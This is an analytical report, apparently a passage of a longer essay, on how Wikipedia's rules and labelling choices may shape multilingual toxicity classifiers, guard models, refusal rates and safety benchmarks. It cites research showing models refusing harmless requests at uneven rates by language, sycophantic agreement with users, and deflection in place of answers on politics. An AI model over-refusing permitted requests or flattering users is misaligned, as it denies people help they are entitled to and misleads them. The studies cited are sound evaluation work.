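Feng and colleagues conclude that models trained on left-leaning text are better at recognising hate speech against minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text are better at recognising it against dominant groups. The figures mostly fit this, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score for hate speech against men. The scores for individual groups have no margins of error, and many of the differences are only one or two points.

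The effect was larger for misinformation. Overall accuracy was 88.8% for the original model and 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The left-leaning models were better at detecting false claims from right-leaning media and worse at detecting those from left-leaning media. The right-leaning models showed the opposite pattern.

Yang and Roberts's headline classifiers also differed more in their errors than in their average accuracy, so a developer who checks only the average could miss this kind of bias.

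Feng and colleagues added political text from only one side, a much stronger slant than a change to one Wikipedia rule would produce. More slanted text also doesn't always have a proportionally larger effect. When they trained RoBERTa longer and on more partisan text, its answers to a political questionnaire did not become extreme.

Labelled examples can weaken such associations, and the experiment used relatively few. The training part of the main hate speech dataset had about 77,000 texts, while current guard models are trained on more than a million. But nearly all of those million may concern other subjects, such as bombs and fraud, and training on them might not correct a false association about a local protest.

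PolyGuard provides limited evidence on how much the base model matters. Kumar and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, from different companies, on the same examples. The resulting guard models scored 87.1 and 86.0 at recognising harmful requests across all 17 languages. The difference in pretraining therefore had little effect on the average score, but the two guard models may still have made mistakes on different subjects.

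### Labels from talk pages

Wikipedia's rules can affect a classifier more directly when developers use its discussions as labelled examples. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a classifier for personal attacks trained on comments from English Wikipedia's talk pages. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops tools against online abuse.

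They started with 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. In a random sample, fewer than 1% were attacks, too few to train a classifier well. They therefore added comments by users whom administrators had blocked for breaking Wikipedia's rule against personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block.

| Sample | Comments | Share that were attacks | Approximate number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
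| Random | 37,611 | 0.9% | 340 |
| Around a block | 78,126 | 16.9% | 13,200 |

More than 97% of the attacks in the dataset therefore came from users whom administrators had blocked. If administrators had punished different behaviour, the classifier would have learned from different attacks.

Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower, not the administrators, decided the labels. At least ten workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Workers had to pass a test before starting, and the researchers removed those who later got too many check questions wrong. The workers still disagreed often, with an agreement score of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

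Independent labels limit the damage unfair blocking could do. If researchers had sampled comments by the Croatian editor whom administrators blocked for pointing out far-right bias, the workers could have labelled a polite complaint as harmless, giving the classifier an example of criticism that isn't abuse. But labelling can't fix the problem caused by administrators who protect abusive allies from blocks. Those allies' comments would appear only in the random sample, where attacks are rare, so the classifier might not learn to recognise their abuse.

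Disagreement between the workers was also useful. The researchers compared training the classifier on the majority's verdict (attack or not) with training it on the share of workers who considered a comment an attack, so that seven votes out of ten counted as 0.7. Using the shares produced a better classifier, even at predicting the majority's view. The best version was about as good as the combined judgment of three workers.

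A related dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains more than 100,000 English comments that Crowdflower workers rated as toxic or healthy. Jigsaw also released comments from non-English talk pages. According to the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, these comments are in French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, and a comment counts as toxic if most annotators said so.

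The multilingual comments could teach a classifier how insults differ between languages, but researchers often used them only for testing. *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* (2021) notes that earlier studies trained classifiers on English comments and tested them in other languages. For its own experiments, it split 2,500 Italian, 2,500 Spanish and 3,000 Turkish comments into training and test sets, far fewer than the 159,571 comments in Jigsaw's English set.

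Talk-page comments seem to matter less for current guard models. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor the developers of HaloGuard list them among their main sources of training examples. However, Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard on toxic texts from a dataset called "jigsaw", and the larger Qwen version caught 83% of them. Jigsaw has released several datasets, so the name alone doesn't show whether these texts came from Wikipedia.

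### Reverts as labels

The Wikimedia Foundation's models for detecting vandalism learn directly from editors' decisions. They are trained on past edits, with reverted edits labeled as bad. The models estimate how likely editors are to revert a new edit, so that volunteers can check the most suspicious ones first. Using reverts as labels avoids paying people to judge each edit, but it makes the labels depend on what editors chose to undo.

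A change in the rules can change the training data. When the Portuguese edition began requiring an account to edit, the number of edits reverted within 48 hours fell by almost half. A model trained on older edits would overestimate how much vandalism the edition now receives. Developers could correct this by retraining it on recent edits.

Biased enforcement is harder to correct. A vandalism model trained on edits from the years of the Croatian takeover could learn to score corrections to the Jasenovac article as likely damage. Volunteers using its scores would check those corrections first and might revert more of them, which would produce more biased labels.

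These models judge encyclopedia edits, and most reverted edits are not dangerous the way instructions for making a weapon are. The models' mistakes would reach a chatbot only if a developer reused a model or its labels. Kumar and colleagues and *HaloGuard 1.0* do not list reverts among the sources of their examples.

### When a habit looks like a fact about the language

Deletion discussions provide another kind of label, because participants usually state what they want. In *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023) collected such comments from the English, German and Turkish editions. They trained models to predict each editor's position (delete, keep, merge or comment only) and the policy the editor relied on.

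They could use only comments that named a policy, which made up 21.4% of all comments in the English edition, 2.7% in the German and 2.2% in the Turkish. Their counts give the following shares of each label.

| Label | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 63.7% | 55.6% | 46.6% |
| Keep | 24.7% | 39.3% | 27.1% |
| Comment | 7.1% | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Merge | 4.4% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Number of comments | 437,770 | 8,637 | 930 |

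These figures don't show that English editors are the most inclined to delete articles. Editors who want a deletion may be more likely to name a policy than those who oppose it, and this habit may vary between editions. German editors could support deletion just as often but rarely cite a policy.

A classifier doesn't know why the shares differ. It can recognise the language from the words, so it can learn how common each label is in that language and use this when a comment is ambiguous. In simplified form, it combines the two like this:

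`odds of "delete" = odds in the training data × strength of the evidence in the comment`

The odds of "delete" are 63.7 to 36.3, or 1.76, in the English data and 46.6 to 53.4, or 0.87, in the Turkish data. If a comment's words fit "delete" and the other labels equally well, the strength of the evidence is 1, and the classifier gives "delete" a probability of 64% in English and 47% in Turkish. With a threshold of 50%, it labels the English comment "delete" and the Turkish one something else, although their content is the same.

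The mistake would get worse if someone used the classifier outside Wikipedia. Kaffee and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their models to other platforms' rules. A forum could then receive different recommendations for Turkish and English, even if its users complain equally often in both languages, because of how Wikipedia's editors cite policies.

Their experiments don't test this directly. When they trained the same models on all three languages together, the models got worse at recognising what German editors wanted but better at recognising what Turkish editors wanted. English comments made up 98% of the combined training data, so the models may have applied patterns from English discussions to German ones. But the improvement in Turkish suggests that the models also learned something useful from the English comments.

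HaloGuard's developers saw a guard model learn this kind of false rule. The training data for an early version included translations only of harmful requests, so almost every text in a non-Latin script was harmful. The model learned to treat the script itself as a warning sign. It rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The developers fixed this by translating the harmless examples too. Some imbalance remains, with harmful examples making up 45% of those in English but 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, partly because translation programs refused to translate some harmful requests. The imbalance could make the guard model more lenient in these languages than in English. In early experiments, Qwen3Guard's developers found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made their model accept some borderline texts it had previously flagged.

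### What else makes classifiers uneven?

Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard on hate speech in 11 languages. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged difficult but harmless sentences and how often they missed hateful ones without slurs or open insults. The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as many people write Hindi online.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, hateful missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hateful missed |
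|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The results are for the largest Qwen3Guard model. Both guard models are meant to check requests to a chatbot, so moderating hate speech is not their usual task.

Translation faults are an obvious possible cause, since much of the training data is translated. HaloGuard's developers found that one program kept repeating itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba translations. Another program refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal ended up in the data as a harmless example. Automatic checks of translations can also fail. In a trial with Amharic, the checking program rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations. The developers added filters for repeated words and refusals, and switched off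 the faulty check for some African languages.

Bad translations don't seem to be the main problem for PolyGuard's 17 languages. Kumar and colleagues had people rate the translation quality of 50 examples per language, and the average was 81 out of 100. Judgments of whether a text was harmful almost always matched between the English original and the translation. The raters agreed much less with one another, at 0.46 on the scale where 1 is perfect, almost the same as for Wikipedia's talk-page comments. Removing the worst translations and retraining did not consistently improve the results.

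An accurate translation can still be a poor training example because it keeps the people, laws and insults of the original. Training data made from translations may therefore lack the forms that abuse takes locally. Kumar and colleagues included real conversations in PolyGuard's training data partly for variety. Leaving them out lowered the Qwen-based version's scores on most tests, though results for the other base model were mixed.

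Scarce data probably explains some of the weakness in smaller languages. *PL-Guard* (2025) describes gaps in safety tools even for Polish, which has far more digital text than most languages. But the number of labelled examples cannot fully explain the differences in the table. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training examples and German 3.0%, yet the model missed four times as much hate speech in Arabic as in German. PolyGuard also did much worse in Arabic, even though its developers translated the same English examples into every language.

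Script and spelling may explain more of the Hindi result. HaloGuard's developers told their translation program to write Hindi only in Devanagari, its usual script. If other developers did the same, their guard models would have been trained on little of the Latin-letter Hindi used in the test. The confusion between names and ordinary words that Naous and Xu found may partly explain the Arabic result.

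Dialect can cause errors even in a language with plenty of data. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The problem came partly from the labels, since annotators rated fewer tweets as offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. An encyclopedia's polite, standard prose would not teach a classifier how people talk in that dialect, but neither would many other written sources.

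Classifiers also rely heavily on particular words. A keyword list that Sabadin and colleagues tested caught some subtle hate speech because it contained terms such as "gay" and "black", but the same terms caused many of its false alarms. In Arabic, the list matched so few words that it flagged only 4% of the harmless sentences and missed all the hateful ones. The small Qwen3Guard model flagged about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted or answered hate speech to oppose it.

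Using the same threshold for every language can add to these differences. One toxicity classifier gave typical harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. It missed 54% of the subtle hate speech in French and 25% in Portuguese. A developer could change both error rates by setting a different threshold for each language, without changing the training text.

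These causes don't rule out an effect of Wikipedia's rules, but they make it hard to detect. By the earlier estimate, Wikipedia supplies about 0.4% of the easily collected text in both Arabic and German, so its share cannot explain why guard models do so much worse in Arabic. The largest differences in the table are in missed hate speech, whereas an edition that wrongly calls people extremists would be more likely to cause false alarms. Qwen3Guard's false alarm rate varied much less, from 20% to 31% across the 11 languages. But the test would probably miss a false alarm about the harbour protest, because its sentences are about broad groups such as women, Muslims and disabled people rather than local events.

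## Do the differences explain why refusals vary by language?

The differences probably don't explain most of the variation in refusals. Language models refuse more often in some languages than in others, but no study appears to have traced such a gap to Wikipedia content. New safety training alone can change the gap. In one experiment, it cut the share of harmless French requests that a model refused from 24% to 5%, with no change to the model's pretraining. Wikipedia's wording is more likely to matter for questions about disputed borders, wars and politicians. Models' answers on these subjects vary by language, but there is much less evidence on refusals.

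### How much do refusals vary?

Many tests combine over-refusal and failures to refuse harmful requests in a single safety score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (January 2026) tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union ran the tests, translating more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Human reviewers judged whether each response was safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's.

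Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The gap was largest for attempts to trick the model, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Most results come from a single run with few reviewers per language, so small gaps may be due to chance. The share of acceptable responses also doesn't show how often the models refused harmless requests.

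Results look far less consistent in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's responses to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

That is a very strict measure. If a model had an independent 85% chance of giving a prompt its usual label in each language, all 12 labels would match only 14% of the time (0.85 to the power of 12). On a separate measure of consistency, the models scored between 58% and 85%. The labels also overlapped, because GPT-4o was instructed to count an "appropriate refusal" as safe but to use another label for clear refusals. Two nearly identical refusals could therefore count as a disagreement.

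*IndicSafe* also included 125 harmless prompts per language. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 62% of them in Punjabi and 30% in Bengali. Qwen 1.5, another small and now old model, refused the most in Hindi (34%), although Hindi has far more digital text than most of the other languages tested, so scarcer text doesn't always lead to more over-refusal.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 60 languages. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same sentence structure. The table shows how often four models answered the harmful requests and refused the harmless ones.

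| Model | Harmful answered, English originals | Harmful answered, translated variants | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Dutch | Harmless refused, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 27.8% | 1.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

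Olmo was more cautious in English than in most other languages, while Llama was less cautious in English. Llama refused 27.8% of Dutch requests. The Dutch Wikipedia is an unlikely reason, because the developers of the other three models could use the same edition and their models refused far fewer Dutch requests.

These requests were written to resemble dangerous ones. Models refuse ordinary questions much less often, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them overall and 2% in Zulu, its highest rate. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

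### Other explanations for the gaps

Most safety training is in English, so a model may learn to react to English words rather than to their meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 English prompts about social groups and none of the Swahili prompts built from the same templates. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts that contained the words "Black person". These results are consistent with a safeguard that depends on English wording, though the test cannot show what happened inside the model.

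Poor comprehension can look like a safety failure, because an incoherent answer isn't a refusal even if it gives a criminal no useful help. In the joint exercise, one model received a question in Telugu about a man in Yokohama. It produced incoherent Telugu, then switched to English and discussed the actress Reese Witherspoon.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using finished replies instead of asking models to write their own. The researchers gave six models a user's opinion and two replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which reply each model assigned the higher probability. In languages nearly absent from the models' instruction-following training, such as Khmer and Lao, the agreeing reply got the higher probability 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in widely used languages.

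For Qwen 2.5, the gap was 18 points on neutral topics such as entertainment and 20 on dangerous ones such as illegal activities. If slanted text about particular subjects were the main cause, the gap should vary more by topic. Shah and colleagues link the gap to how much training a model has had in a language and how many pieces its software splits each word into. Both affect how well a model handles a language, whatever that language's Wikipedia contains. However, the study measured preferences between two prepared replies, which are not the same as refusals in conversation.

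Test prompts can also change in translation. One prompt in the joint exercise involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. A model that helped with the request would do nothing wrong there, but could still lose marks.

Small additions to a prompt can affect refusals more than its language does. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on requests that look dangerous but are mostly harmless. Averaged over five topics, Llama 3.1 refused 17% of requests in French and 16% in German. When a supreme-court context was placed before the same requests, it refused 46% in French and 52% in German. A translator who makes a request sound slightly more official could therefore create a larger gap in refusals than the languages themselves.

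Graders make more mistakes in some languages too. In the joint exercise, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Still, more than 80% of the differences between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses rather than grading errors.

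AI judges seem to agree more about over-refusal than about responses to harmful requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a second model grade 2,504 responses to harmless requests, its agreement score with the first was 0.90 out of 1. For harmful requests, the scores with two other judges were 0.40 and 0.46.

### What happens when only the safety training changes?

Neuwinger and colleagues created training examples in many languages by removing the dangerous words from English requests, translating the resulting templates, and filling the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, some of them specific to the local culture. They then trained models on refusals of the harmful versions and helpful answers to the harmless ones. Finally, they trained each model to prefer its own good responses to its bad ones.

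The safety training examples covered English and 43 other languages. The researchers also tested 16 languages that were not in the examples, including Armenian, Basque, Urdu and Welsh. The pretrained models stayed the same, so a change in refusals had to come from the new training. The table averages over-refusal across the languages in each group.

| Model | English | 43 languages in the safety training | 16 held-out languages |
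|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8% → 6.2% | 11.4% → 6.5% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 2.3% → 14.1% |

All three models became much better at refusing harmful requests, even in the held-out languages. The share of harmful requests they answered in those languages fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo, and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama.

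The change in over-refusal varied widely by language. Apertus's rate fell from 24.0% to 4.8% in French and from 8.9% to 4.0% in Armenian, so the 15-point gap between them nearly disappeared. But its rate rose from 3.4% to 12.3% in Basque and from 0% to 27.3% in Yoruba. Olmo's rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and hardly changed in English. Olmo over-refused more in English than in most other languages before the training, and less afterwards.

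The figures for individual languages are rough. At least one language had fewer than 30 responses that the researchers could score, so an extreme value such as Yoruba's may come from a very small sample. Native and fluent speakers also agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, which suggests that some of the refusals were reasonable.

Safety training can narrow, widen or reverse a gap in refusals between two languages without any change to the pretraining text. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence that the languages' pretraining texts differ in slant, and even weaker evidence that their Wikipedia editions do.

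The experiment doesn't rule out an influence from pretraining. Olmo and Llama learned from the same mix of examples, yet Olmo ended with nearly four times as much over-refusal on average. Differences in their pretraining or in the developers' own safety training could explain this. For Apertus, the developers' safety training mattered little. Average over-refusal ended at 7.7% when Neuwinger and colleagues started from the version without the developers' instruction training, and at 6.3% when they started from the finished chatbot.

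Pretraining also gives a model the links between languages that let it apply in Armenian what it learned in French. But those links depend mostly on how much text the model has seen and how well it has learned each language, so a Wikipedia edition's rule on newspapers would have almost no effect on them.

The test requests mainly concern subjects such as hacking, chemical weapons, fraud and harassment. Differences between the editions' rules should hardly affect refusals on these subjects, because editors have little reason to disagree about whether, for example, nerve gas is dangerous. An experiment could turn out differently on subjects they have more reason to disagree about, such as whether a group of protesters are extremists.

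### Borders, wars and political figures

Models answer some political questions differently depending on the language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The score is agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the average score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

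The scores tended to lean further towards Russia in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in training text may be responsible, but did not examine that text. Weak language ability could also play a part. The score closest to zero, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A model that works poorly in Sango might give every statement a middling rating, which would look like sympathy for Russia. This explanation fits the Russian and Mandarin scores poorly, because models work well in both languages.

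These differences are in models' answers, and refusals may not follow the same pattern. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models, some of them Chinese, that accept both images and text. All nine followed the Chinese state's framing more often in Chinese than in English, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But overall, they refused slightly less often in Chinese. Slanted text may therefore lead a model to repeat the slant rather than decline to answer.

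Politics triggers many refusals of harmless requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models by asking them to rewrite hateful messages without the hate. In French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, the models wrongly refused most often when a message concerned a political ideology. The paper attributes this pattern to moderation habits that models learned from English. A common cause is plausible, since five Wikipedia communities with different rules would be unlikely to produce the same result. Wrong refusals still varied by language on other subjects, and messages about culture led to more of them in French.

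Some of the best evidence on political refusals concerns China, where companies must restrict politically sensitive content. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Chinese companies' models refused the version about China substantially more often.

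These models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. Training on pro-government text alone would be unlikely to make a model refuse to help with a pro-government rally. A rule against organising crowds, whoever they support, would better explain these refusals. But Liu and colleagues warn that their experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining, later training and company policy.

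In Chinese, the same models shifted from explicit refusals towards deflection, such as changing the subject. A test that counts only explicit refusals would miss the deflection and could make a model seem more willing to discuss politics in Chinese than it is.

Refusals also vary by language on questions about a democracy's politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. When the prompts included more background, Grok refused 50 to 73% of them in French but 22 to 27% in German. Gemini refused 98% of the short German prompts but 13% of the German prompts with full background. This gap is larger than Grok's gap between French and German, so the amount of background in a prompt can matter more than its language.

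Tests can count a model's lack of information as a refusal. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) found that Microsoft's Bing Chat gave no answer to 14% of Russian and 10% of Ukrainian prompts about political claims, but this count combined refusals with irrelevant nonsense. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), some apparent refusals to discuss political figures were only statements that the model had no information about the person. A Wikipedia edition's notability rules could affect such a count. If editors reject an article on a local politician whom few other websites cover, a model may have no information about them, and the test would count a response saying so as a refusal.

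## Do safety tests themselves draw on Wikipedia?

Some safety tests draw on Wikipedia, though tests of dangerous requests generally don't need to. Two large studies of how chatbots describe political figures included only people with articles in six specific Wikipedia editions, and a test on disputed territories takes its answer key from one English Wikipedia article. Wikipedia editors' decisions can therefore change a model's score on such tests even if the model learned nothing from Wikipedia.

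### Which tests use it?

The joint testing exercise and the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues did not rely on Wikipedia. They used translated prompts and human or AI graders. Graders don't need a reference article to recognize a reply that explains how to commit fraud.

Tests of facts and political views are different, because evaluators have to choose the subjects and often have to decide which answers are correct.

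| Kind of test | What evaluators take from Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Nothing, in the two examples above |
| Detection of toxic comments | Sometimes comments from talk pages |
| Descriptions of political figures | The list of people, and summaries to check the descriptions |
| Hallucination (false or unsupported statements) | Passages or reference articles |
| Disputed territories | The list of territories and the answer key |

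### Choosing people by fame

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, examined whether a model's assessments of political figures depend on the language of the question and on who made the model. The researchers started with Pantheon, a dataset of 88,937 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. The dataset records how many language editions have an article on each person.

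The test includes only people with a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. If Arabic Wikipedia's editors decide that a Chilean senator isn't notable, the test therefore excludes her in Spanish too.

Buyl and colleagues then gave each person a popularity score:

`score = ln(L) + ln(V) − ln(CV)`

Here `L` is the number of editions with an article on the person, `V` is the number of page views outside the English edition, and `CV` measures how unevenly the views are spread over time. Politicians needed a score of about 13. If `CV` is 1, a politician with articles in 20 editions needs about 22,000 views to reach this, while one with articles in 80 editions needs about 5,500. Activists, diplomats and political scientists had no minimum score, but most other professions needed 15 or 16.

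This left 3,991 people. The researchers asked 19 models to describe each of them in every UN language the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was.

In Chinese, models rated people with pro-China views relatively favourably, and in Russian they did the same for people who supported Russia or criticised the European Union. In English, French and Spanish, they rated people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism more favourably. GPT-4 had assigned these political labels using only the English Wikipedia summaries, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge may introduce a Western bias.

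Descriptions in Arabic and Chinese were also the most positive overall, and those in Russian the least. The researchers point out that their selection of names may have caused this, if it happened to favour people whom Arabic and Chinese texts describe more positively.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, by Noels, Bied and colleagues, studied refusals using 2,371 people from the same list. The researchers classed 3.3% of 156,486 responses to the request "Tell me about [name]" as refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

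The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen also refused more often when the person was Chinese. But only 57 of the 2,371 people in the sample, about 2%, were born in China, which has about a sixth of the world's population. All 57 have articles in six Wikipedia editions, so the results may not apply to provincial officials or little-known dissidents.

### How a threshold can hide refusals

Suppose a country has 1,000 politicians, and 100 of them are famous enough for a test to include them. A model refuses to discuss 2% of those 100 and 12% of the other 900.

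| | Politicians | Refusal rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous enough for the test | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Not famous enough | 900 | 12% | 108 |
| All | 1,000 | 11% | 110 |

The test measures a refusal rate of 2%, but the true rate is 11%. Suppose several editions relax their notability rules, and another 450 of the politicians qualify for the test. If the model refuses to discuss 12% of these too, the measured rate rises fivefold to about 10%, although the model treats every politician exactly as before.

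The error could also go the other way. Companies may especially restrict discussion of well-known controversial people, as DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo suggests. But models have less information about obscure people, and a test can count a lack of information as a refusal. Noels and colleagues' sample includes nobody below the threshold, so it can't show which effect is larger.

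A threshold may also pass on bias from deletion discussions. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) found that editors nominate women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's. A woman who loses her article in one of the six required editions can't appear in the test. But women who keep their articles may have an advantage. Huq and Ciampaglia cite research in which women with articles scored higher than men on average, on measures that included the number of editions covering them.

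### Grading answers against an article

Both studies also used Wikipedia to check that a model had described the right person. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each description with the Wikipedia summary in the language of the question. They told it to accept a description that "vaguely" matched, even if years or places differed. A disagreement between editions about a politician's record would rarely affect such a lenient check.

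In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used Wikipedia articles as references to estimate how often models from six families hallucinate in 30 languages. They trained a detector to mark the hallucinated words in a model's answer, given the reference article. The share of hallucinated words had no apparent link to how much digital text a language has. Smaller models and models that support more languages hallucinated more.

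A detector like this can penalise a model for including facts that an article leaves out. If editors have removed every claim that rests on a rejected newspaper, a true answer that includes one of these claims may look unsupported. People who checked sample answers for the study put 19% of the errors they marked in a category for unverifiable statements.

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) largely avoided this problem by giving each model a Wikipedia passage and asking a question about it. An answer counts as a hallucination if it departs from the passage. Qwen3-14B hallucinated in 2% of its English answers, 4% of its German answers, 12% of its Danish answers and 26% of its Icelandic answers. Some of this gap may come from false alarms, which Thoresen and Smart consider more likely in languages with less training text.

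The test measures how closely a model follows a text, so the score doesn't change if another edition contradicts the text. But if the passage is wrong, the model has to repeat the error to pass. If the passage had come from the Croatian article on Jasenovac as it stood during the takeover, a model would have gained a point for calling the concentration camp a "collection and labor camp".

Disagreement matters much more if the model has to answer from memory. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the English edition and the national edition in the harbour example disagree on 50 of them, including whether the dockworkers were extremists. A model's answers always match the English edition in both languages. If evaluators grade each language against its own edition, the error rate is 0% in English and 5% in the national language.

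The five-point gap comes entirely from the grading. Evaluators could remove it by grading both languages against the English edition, but they would then be treating the English account as correct even where it is wrong.

### Disputed territories

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, created BorderLines, a set of 726 questions about 251 disputed territories taken from English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes as of May 2023. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, and the test repeats it in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. The correct answer is the country that Wikipedia's list shows as controlling the territory. For 90 territories, the list shows no single country in control, so there is no correct answer.

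GPT-4's English answers matched the answer key for 79.5% of the other 161 territories. It named the country in control 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. It answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian when asked about Crimea, but on Taiwan and the Golan Heights it gave the same answer in both claimants' languages.

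Each of the 161 territories counts for about 0.6 percentage points of GPT-4's score. If English Wikipedia editors changed the country listed for eight of them, the score could move by five points with no change in the model.

The answer key also records who controls a territory, whereas the question is whose territory it is. Israel controls the Golan Heights, but most countries recognise the area as Syrian, so a model that follows international recognition could lose a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such disputes have no ground truth and call their measure "concurrence" instead of accuracy.

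One of the measures compares a model's answers about the same territory in different languages, so it doesn't need the answer key. GPT-4's answers agreed 70.8% of the time. This measure still relies on English Wikipedia for the list of disputes, but not for the right answers.

### When the test supplies the article

A follow-up test, BordIRlines, adds 7,436 passages from 905 Wikipedia articles. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models ten passages with each question, much as a search tool would give them to a chatbot. They varied the language of the passages to see whether the answers changed.

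The table shows how much more often each model named the country in control when asked in that country's language than when asked in a rival claimant's language. For example, rates of 60% and 50% would give a relative difference of 20%. A negative number means the model named that country more often in the rivals' languages.

| Model | No passages | Passages in the question's language | Passages in English and all claimants' languages | Passages in a different language from the question |
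|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 3.0% | 3.6% | −4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.5% | 13.0% | −9.0% |
| Command-R | 31.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% | −0.8% |

The paper also reports averages over ten runs, which differ from some of these figures by a few points, but the overall pattern is still clear. Passages from several editions reduced the difference for all four models, and passages in a different language reversed it for three. The models stayed the same, so a test that supplies text from one edition partly measures that edition.

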